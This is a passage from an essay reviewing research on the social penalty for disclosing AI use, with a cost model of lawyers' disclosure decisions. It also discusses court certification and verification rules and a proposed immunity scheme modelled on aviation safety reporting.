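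People who claimed to have used no AI lost slightly more than people whose records proved they had used none. Niszczota and Grützner think that participants suspected those who only claimed it of lying. The difference was less than two percentage points. It was significant in the main analysis, but people who claimed no use did not lose significantly more than people who had no access. People who admitted to relying fully on AI lost a little less than people whose records showed it, perhaps because participants gave some credit for honesty.

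The task makes AI use look worse than it would in most jobs. Nobody needs the emojis counted, so the bonus mainly rewards effort, and someone who uses AI at the press of a button gets it without any. By contrast, a council that commissions a report wants a good report. Participants also judged 13 cases in a row, which kept their attention on AI, and none of the people they judged could choose not to mention using it.

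### Judges who use AI themselves

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large Chinese technology company. In it, 1,026 engineers reviewed the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that reviewers rated engineers as less competent for using AI, at 6.18 instead of 6.80 on an 11-point scale, but did not rate the quality of their code significantly differently. Women lost 0.83 points and men lost 0.41. Reviewers who had not adopted AI took off 0.90 points, while ratings from those who had did not change significantly.

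Engineers who avoid AI penalize those who use it, and fear of this penalty may lead others to avoid it too. After a year, only 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI coding assistant. In a survey of 919 of the engineers, 61% of those who expected hardly any penalty used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. But engineers expected very little penalty on average (below 2 on a seven-point scale), so fear alone can't explain the low uptake.

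People who use AI may have been lenient about disclosed AI use before they adopted it, in which case wider adoption would not remove the penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code at least occasionally. A sample with such high adoption is very unlikely to consist only of people who were already enthusiastic about AI.

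Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. A note with each stated whether AI had helped generate the code and whether the author's title was junior or senior. Disclosing AI help lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The penalty Gai found would have been about 0.28 on the same measure, and the new data rule out an effect that large. A senior title raised the competence rating by 0.18, so information about the author did influence these reviewers.

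Gai's figures imply this result. If only non-users impose the 0.90-point penalty, and they make up 2.2% of reviewers, the average penalty is 0.02 points on an 11-point scale, far too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

Some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the AI note, which would hide a penalty for disclosing AI use. At least some noticed it, since reviewers mentioned AI in their optional comments in 28 of 238 reviews of code with the note and 7 of 236 reviews without it. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools, and its staff may feel they ought to approve of such tools.

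### Help from an AI and work done by an AI

The experiments on colleagues and clients mostly compare some AI use with none. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) varied how much AI use the papers disclosed. The machine-learning conference ICLR requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a statement of how its authors used AI. The researchers took 150 of these papers, replaced only the statement, and had six AI systems review them. The statements ranged from no AI use, through help with grammar, code and research, to an AI agent planning and running the experiments, and then to AI doing everything.

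Across 23,652 reviews, none of the six reviewers rated papers significantly lower for any kind of assistance, with changes between −0.07 and +0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three reviewers significantly lowered their ratings for the AI agent, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and all six lowered them for the AI author, by as much as 4 points in one case.

A half-point difference in rating can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top-rated 27.4% of papers and where only one author at a time discloses using an agent. Disclosure led the three stricter reviewers to reject 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers they would otherwise have accepted, beyond those they would have rejected anyway on a second reading.

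A reviewer may have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues object that the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data, when the doubt should have led them to look harder. That criticism is fair if the reviewer has time to check, but a council reading a consultant's report often doesn't, and how the consultant produced it is then one of the few clues to its reliability. The extreme statement is also the only one disclosing AI use in which the authors do not take responsibility for the content, which may account for some of its penalty.

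These reviewers were AI systems, and Leysen and colleagues know of no experiment that tests whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating. As with people's reactions to emoji counters, the penalty was larger when the AI had a larger role.

### Why people keep quiet

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 freelancers who find work on online platforms. Sixteen disclosed AI use only if the client asked, five disclosed it upfront, and three never did. The others decided case by case or mentioned AI while stressing that they had stayed in control.

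Most of the freelancers who kept quiet thought disclosure was unnecessary, or even awkward, like telling a manager which program they use for email, and did not fear the client's reaction. Many also believed that clients could already tell. In a survey of another 100 freelancers, nearly two-thirds thought that clients could spot AI use most of the time, but the 145 clients whom Hwang and colleagues surveyed were only moderately confident that they could. About 26% of the clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, and 9% of the freelancers said they would. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as consent when the client does not know that AI was used.

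A ban on AI can make people less likely to disclose using it. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to report any use of it, but freelancers often reasoned that reporting it would only prove they had broken the rule. Freelancers were more willing to disclose when the client's policy encouraged AI.

Stigma matters more to some people. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 52 complete survey responses, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks. Some respondents worried that a simple AI label would make others think they had done nothing. One was reluctant to disclose AI help with work they valued: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

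*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) also reports a vignette experiment with 727 people, in which readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be rarest in the cases readers most want to know about.

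### Declared use and actual use

Researchers use AI much more often than they disclose it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles, 2.5% of which included a statement about AI use. In a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% said they used AI somewhere in their work. Leysen and colleagues cite a count from early 2025 that found about 40 journal papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

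Some of this gap has causes other than concealment. Many publishers do not require authors to declare AI help with language alone, which probably accounts for many of the papers with signs of AI in their wording. The 81% includes researchers who used AI for any research task, perhaps only once. Some authors also forget what AI contributed. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had written partly with AI often could not say a week later which ideas were their own.

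Compulsory statements reveal much more AI use, though not always clearly. According to Leysen and colleagues, 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 contained a statement about AI, and nearly all of those mentioned editing or polishing. None of the 160 papers they sampled for 2027, when the section was compulsory, reported using no AI. Twenty-four described an AI agent that had done research work largely by itself. Other statements were vague. AI that helped to "assist with writing this paper" could have done anything from correcting the grammar to producing the analysis. If authors lose half a point for frankly describing an agent's work, a vague statement is safer.

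A survey of 777 researchers, cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that people did not disclose their AI use partly because they thought their use was appropriate and AI use was normal. As AI use becomes normal, people may therefore be both penalized less for disclosing it and less inclined to disclose it, much as people do not declare that they used a spellchecker.

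### Whether the penalty will fade

People may penalise AI users because AI use is still unusual, in which case the penalty should fade as it becomes more common. If they instead penalise AI users because they cannot tell how much of the work the person did, the penalty should last wherever that remains unclear.

The Microsoft experiment is the best evidence that the penalty fades. The note with the code disclosed only that AI had helped, so reviewers didn't know how much the author had written. Reviewers still imposed no penalty, and neither did the adopters in Gai's experiment, who were equally uninformed. In the emoji experiment, punishment rose less steeply with AI use among frequent AI users than among other participants. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that a colleague's AI use reveals less about them once the tools are standard practice.

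Schilke and Reimann, by contrast, found that even people who knew AI well and used it often lost trust in those who disclosed using it. A favourable attitude to technology weakened the penalty but did not remove it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a clear penalty in communication, whether AI had written the message or only helped with it.

The kind of work probably explains much of the conflict. A code reviewer can read the code and test it, so the author's effort hardly matters. An employer reads a cover letter to learn about the applicant, and AI help makes the letter poor evidence of what the applicant can do. The same applies to a student's essay or a personal message. In these cases the reader will care how much the person contributed, however common AI becomes.

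But hidden contributions cannot be the whole cause. Participants in the emoji experiment knew how many answers each person had looked up, and they punished the heaviest users most. The AI reviewers were told plainly that an agent had run the experiments. Showing how much a person contributed should reduce the penalty for someone who did most of the work, but it confirms the reader's suspicion about someone who did little. This may be one reason the detailed disclosure in the news experiment lowered trust and the one-line version did not.

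The penalty therefore seems likely to fade for AI assistance with work that the judge can check. That would include the consultant's report, if the council can look up its references and its officials use chatbots too. The penalty seems likely to last for work that people use to judge its author, and for work that an AI did almost alone. The evidence for fading comes from experiments that compared different groups of people, and none of them followed the same group as its members took up AI. Repeating Schilke and Reimann's experiments every year with the same wording would test this directly. If frequent users come to trust a designer who discloses AI use but still distrust an applicant who does, the penalty depends on the kind of work.

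## When disclosing AI use pays, and which rules change that

People who disclose AI use risk losing some trust each time, while people who keep quiet lose something only if their work contains an error that someone finds and traces to AI. A simple calculation shows when the possible loss from keeping quiet outweighs the loss of trust from disclosing, and what a court or client would have to change to make disclosure worthwhile.

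### The expected cost of disclosure and silence

Take a lawyer deciding whether to tell a judge that AI helped to write a brief. Disclosure costs D for certain, in lost goodwill or lost clients. The brief contains an error with probability e, somebody finds the error with probability f, and they trace it to AI with probability t. The lawyer then faces one of three sanctions: S1 if the lawyer disclosed the AI use, S0 if the error looks like an ordinary mistake, or S2 if the judge concludes that the lawyer concealed the AI. The expected costs are:

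- disclosure: D + e·f·S1
- silence: e·f·[(1 − t)·S0 + t·S2]

Suppose, with invented figures, that e = 0.05, f = 0.4 and t = 0.8, and that the sanctions are S1 = $3,000, S0 = $2,000 and S2 = $20,000. If somebody finds an error, the silent lawyer pays an average of 0.2 × $2,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,400. This happens with one brief in fifty (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02), so silence costs an average of $328 per brief. A lawyer who disclosed has the same one-in-fifty chance of a $3,000 sanction, which costs an average of $60 per brief. Disclosure therefore pays only if D is below $268.

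If disclosure led one client in a hundred to take a $30,000 case elsewhere, D would be $300 and staying silent would cost less than disclosing, even though the sanction for concealment is nearly seven times the sanction after disclosure.

The answer changes once the lawyer discovers an error that nobody else has noticed. Volunteering it costs a certain $3,000, while silence costs an expected f × $16,400, where f is the chance of discovery, so volunteering pays if f exceeds about 0.18. At the original 0.4, silence would cost $6,560, more than twice as much as volunteering. If volunteering also costs $1,000 in goodwill, f has to exceed about 0.24. A lawyer must correct a known falsehood even if silence would cost less, but a consultant with no such duty could reasonably keep quiet about the chatbot when delivering a report and speak up after finding that it had invented a study.

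A partial correction is worse than either full disclosure or silence. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the lawyers filed a motion to replace two fake cases, which they described as typing errors, and this gave the judges something to ask about at the hearing. The motion raised the chance of discovery without earning the lower sanction that comes with full disclosure.

### Silence followed by an honest answer

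The formula treats everyone who doesn't disclose AI use in advance as concealing it. But a lawyer can file a brief without mentioning AI and admit using it as soon as an error comes to light. If the judge then imposes the same 3,000 penalty, this costs 60 per brief and avoids the disclosure cost D, so it is cheaper than advance disclosure whenever D is above zero. It is also close to the most common practice among the freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed, who disclosed AI use only when a client asked.

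Admitting AI use late may earn less credit than disclosing it early. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. If the sanction after a late admission were 5,000, staying silent and admitting the use later would cost 100 per brief, and advance disclosure would be cheaper if D were below 40.

The plan also depends on the lawyer admitting AI use if an error comes to light. Denying it then costs 2,000 + 18,000t on average, where t is the chance that the judge traces the error to AI, against 3,000 for admitting it. Lying is therefore cheaper only if t is below one in eighteen. The chance is far higher than that for a nonexistent case with a volume and page number that match nothing.

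### What the findings on blame change

Each finding on blame and detection changes one of these terms. Using the same invented figures, the next table shows the highest D at which advance disclosure still beats concealment when one term changes at a time.

| Change | Highest D worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | 268 |
| The lawyer checks carefully (e = 0.01) | 54 |
| Errors are easier to spot (f = 0.8) | 536 |
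| AI use leaves few traces (t = 0.1) | 16 |
| Judges are gentler with those who disclosed (S1 = 1,000) | 308 |
| Judges are harsher with those who disclosed (S1 = 6,000) | 208 |
| Concealment costs no more than an admitted error (S2 = 3,000) | Below zero |

Experiments on blame mostly bear on S1. In the bank experiments, people held an employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, which would raise S1. Jurors were probably gentler with doctors who followed a wrong recommendation than with unaided ones, which would lower it. But doubling S1 reduces the highest worthwhile D by only 60, because the lawyer faces that sanction on one brief in fifty. Small differences in how much people blame AI users and others therefore hardly affect the decision to disclose in advance, which depends much more on the punishment for concealment and the chance of tracing the error.

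A radiologist who overruled a correct AI faces a heavy sanction if that becomes known (a high S1). But if the hospital stores the AI's alert with the scan, it will almost certainly become known (t is nearly 1), so staying silent offers almost no protection.

The chance of discovery depends on the kind of error. The judges in *Lnu* wrote that nonexistent cases are the most notorious AI errors, but that real cases cited for something they do not support may do more harm in the long run because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that these less visible errors appear in 933 of the 2,203 court matters in one public tracker, a count that includes only errors somebody caught.

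Demir also tested how often AI makes them. Each model had to choose which of several summaries matched a cited case, or answer that none did. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case. Six generative models still chose a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those items. The test is artificial, since a lawyer would seldom give a chatbot such a list, but it suggests that e is well above 0.05 for anyone who files such answers without reading them.

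A careful user gains little from disclosing because they make few errors that could be sanctioned. In the table, disclosing is worth at most 54 to the careful lawyer and 268 to the less careful one. If people decided on this basis alone, those who disclosed would tend to be the less careful users, and clients would be right to trust them less. But people also disclose because they are honest, which counteracts this effect.

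### Why silence ought to unravel

According to one economic argument, hiding AI use should be impossible in the long run. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the argument in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it.

Suppose five freelancers offer a client similar reports. The client would pay $1,000 for the one written without AI, and $900, $800, $700 or $600 for the others, depending on how much AI did. A client who cannot tell the reports apart pays the average, $800, so the freelancers with the $1,000 and $900 reports gain by proving how they work. The client then knows that any silent freelancer has one of the other three reports and offers $700, so the freelancer with the $800 report also discloses. The offer to the remaining two drops to $650, and the one with the $700 report discloses. The client can then infer how much AI the last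 freelancer used.

The argument assumes that proof is free. If it costs each freelancer $120, the one worth $1,000 provides it, then the one worth $900 does, and then disclosure stops. Paying for proof would leave the freelancer worth $800 with $680, less than the $700 the client offers anyone who stays silent.

It also assumes that clients notice silence and think the worst, and that everyone agrees on which news is bad. Hwang and colleagues found that clients expected more unprompted disclosure than freelancers did, but often thought it less necessary once they had set an explicit AI policy. A client with such a policy may take silence as a sign that the freelancer followed it. Clients in the study also disagreed about AI use, with 39% wanting freelancers to use it as much as possible and 14% discouraging it entirely. A freelancer who doesn't know a client's preference therefore has no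 clear reason to disclose AI use unprompted.

The assumption that people can prove what they disclose fails most badly. A saved conversation proves that someone used a chatbot, but nothing proves that someone did not. Even a log of keystrokes cannot, because a person can retype a chatbot's answer. Hwang and colleagues found that freelance platforms offer no tools for detecting AI use. In the emoji experiment, an unproven claim to have used no AI protected people's bonuses almost as well as a record did, so a false claim would probably have worked too. When anyone can claim to have used no AI, people who really used none cannot set themselves apart, so the process never starts.

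The threat of a large enough punishment for lying can make a denial of AI use credible without proof. A judge can punish a lawyer for a false statement, so a lawyer's denial is more credible than a freelancer's. But the threat does little to deter a false denial by a lawyer who used AI only to tidy some sentences, because that lawyer is very unlikely to be caught.

"I checked every citation" is much easier to test, because one nonexistent case disproves it. Courts have had to choose which of these two claims to ask lawyers to make.

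### Certificates of AI use

In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring every filer to certify either that nobody had used generative AI to draft the document or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy (text reprinted in Strench, 2023). If the certificate was false, the court could have struck the document or sanctioned the filer.

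In the model, a lawyer who must sign a certificate can no longer keep quiet and answer honestly later. The lawyer must either accept D or sign a false statement, so the highest D worth accepting rises from zero to 268. A certificate may also remind lawyers to check, which would lower e. Rodriguez's study of Rule 11 cites law professor Raymond Brescia, who argues that disclosure rules complement sanctions because some harms are better prevented than punished.

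The sharpest criticism came from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. Its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) contrasts a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to write a whole motion with one who asks it to make a finished section clearer. The certificate would have put both in the same category. The second lawyer might stop using a helpful tool for fear of the judge's suspicion, or might falsely deny using it, since nobody can detect that kind of help. The model supports this concern. With careful checking (e = 0.01) and few traces (t = 0.1), the second lawyer should pay only about $3 to disclose, so almost any loss of goodwill from disclosing makes lying cheaper.

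The Institute for Justice also pointed out that lawyers may not know what they are certifying, because they may copy text from a colleague's research memo into a brief without knowing that an AI tool wrote it. It preferred wording that would have had filers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, without revealing whether there was any. That wording meets the objection about suspicion because every lawyer would sign the same statement.

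The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI rule in June 2024 after many lawyers told it that existing rules already guarded against false information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense." In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, the retired federal judge Paul Grimm called the decision a "wise choice". In *Fletcher* (2026), however, the court described the problem as "getting worse—not better", according to Legal Newsline.

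That does not prove the decision wrong. Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, signed a brief she had not properly checked and then misled the judges about it. She might well have signed a false certificate too. The judges could then have punished her for that lie as well, but the certificate would not have prevented the first one.

Other courts have adopted disclosure rules. Judges in Cherokee County, near Atlanta, now require a disclaimer on motions that use AI. The requirement came after Georgia's Supreme Court banned a prosecutor from appearing before it because of AI-drafted filings in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026).

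The *Lnu* judges made disclosure part of a sanction. The sworn statements they required from Sethi's firm must also name any AI tool used, and the signer must certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that every authority exists. This avoids the Institute for Justice's main objection, because it burdens only a firm whose lawyers have already misled a court.

### Duties to check, whatever the source

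Most of the newer rules ask lawyers to vouch for accuracy. In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Lnu*, invited comments on a note to its Rule 32-1, which governs the form of briefs. The note took effect in December 2025. According to the text printed in the court's *Circuit Rule Revisions 2025* (2025), the rules do not directly regulate how anyone produces a filing, whether alone, through a subordinate or with generative AI. Whoever signs a filing attests that they have reviewed it and are responsible for its contents. The judges in *Lnu* relied on this when they wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing, not by how the research was done.

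Texas has proposed a stricter rule. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone who signs a filing would represent that they have verified it, including that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". In its comment, the court gives AI as the main reason for the change but says that checking matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". The court published the draft in June 2026 and expected it to take effect on 1 October.

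Under the draft, a signer who trusted a chatbot could break the promise about fabricated citations despite honestly believing that the case existed. That promise is unqualified, whereas the signer vouches only "to the best of the signer's knowledge" that the filing is not groundless. Texas's existing rule punishes a groundless filing only if the lawyer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. The draft would therefore close most of the gap that let Michael Cohen's lawyer escape sanctions in New York. Judges would still have some room for leniency, since they must presume good faith, keep sanctions proportionate, and either try lesser sanctions before contempt or dismissal or explain why those would not be enough.

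California's State Bar has proposed adding to the rule on candour a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, according to Demir. Lawyers now break that rule mainly by knowingly misleading a court, so the change might blur the distinction between carelessness and deceit that has helped honest AI users. Florida adopted a rule under which a lawyer's signature represents that the lawyer has verified the authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

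Rules that ignore the source of an error make S0 equal to S1. If both are 3,000, denying AI use costs 3,000 + 17,000t, which is more than admitting it however small the chance of exposure. The *Lnu* judges' remark that there is "no upside" to denying AI use is strictly true only under this condition. Such rules do not make advance disclosure pay, but they remove the reason to lie later. According to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), New York's courts took this approach in an October 2026 guide that requires lawyers to verify every citation and document that they did so, but does not require them to disclose AI use.

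Some verification rules apply only when somebody used AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Denver now requires human review of all filings that use AI. Connecticut's judges require filers to verify AI output and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Rules like these could encourage lawyers to hide AI use if judges punish a breach more heavily than an ordinary false citation. With S1 at 6,000 and S0 at 2,000, lying about AI would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 22%, compared with 6% before. A lawyer might take that chance with a misattributed quotation, which could plausibly be an editing slip.

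### Immunity for people who report their own errors

None of these rules rewards a lawyer for reporting an error that nobody has found. Rule 11 comes closest by giving lawyers 21 days to withdraw a filing after an opponent complains, but that helps only lawyers who have already been caught. Rodriguez proposes ending this protection for hallucinated authorities. A court could instead keep it only for lawyers who report the error first, which would encourage them to report errors rather than wait for a complaint.

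American aviation has worked this way for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had misread the same approach instructions six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

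Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report errors and near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove the names, publish the lessons and alert the authorities to hazards. Each reporter gets a dated strip as proof of reporting. The system has received well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

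FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports as evidence against the people who sent them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified
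- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

In the model, this brings S1 close to zero, and D is also close to zero because NASA keeps names confidential. Reporting is then the better choice, no matter how unlikely discovery is. The FAA gives up some deterrence in return for information, but the conditions keep that loss small by excluding deliberate or dangerous violations and repeat offenders.

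Copying the scheme for AI errors would require an independent body to receive the reports and a promise of immunity from every body that could punish the reporter. That promise would be harder to get for lawyers than for pilots. One agency licenses every American pilot, but a lawyer answers to a state bar and to each judge separately, and a promise from either would not bind an Ontario-style tribunal or a federal appeals court. Legislatures or supreme courts would have to write the immunity into the rules.

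Confidentiality is the other obstacle. A pilot's near miss is over by the time the report arrives, but a fake case stays in the brief until someone tells the judge and the other side. Lawyers would therefore need to correct the error openly with the court as well as report it anonymously. Even if they escaped the fine, they would still face the embarrassment, so D would remain. The anonymous reports would still be valuable, because thousands of people use the same AI models and one lawyer's false citation may warn others about theirs. Charlotin's database can provide such warnings only for errors that somebody caught.

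The drafters would also have to decide whether pasting in an unread citation is inadvertent. In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), the Ninth Circuit considered an airline captain who landed at the wrong town's airport in Wyoming, reported it to NASA and sought immunity. The judges compared someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. The second person doesn't want a spill but has chosen to risk one, so the spill is not inadvertent. The judges refused the captain immunity. By that test, a lawyer who misses one false citation while checking forty has made an inadvertent error, but a lawyer who checked none has not.

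A council and its consultant could encourage disclosure through their contract, without legislation. The contract could require the consultant to check every reference, and waive financial penalties for any false reference the consultant reports within ten days of finding it, as long as the consultant kept a record of the checks. The council would then learn about the invented study before it closed the pool, or at worst soon afterwards, and the consultant would have no reason to call it a typing error.
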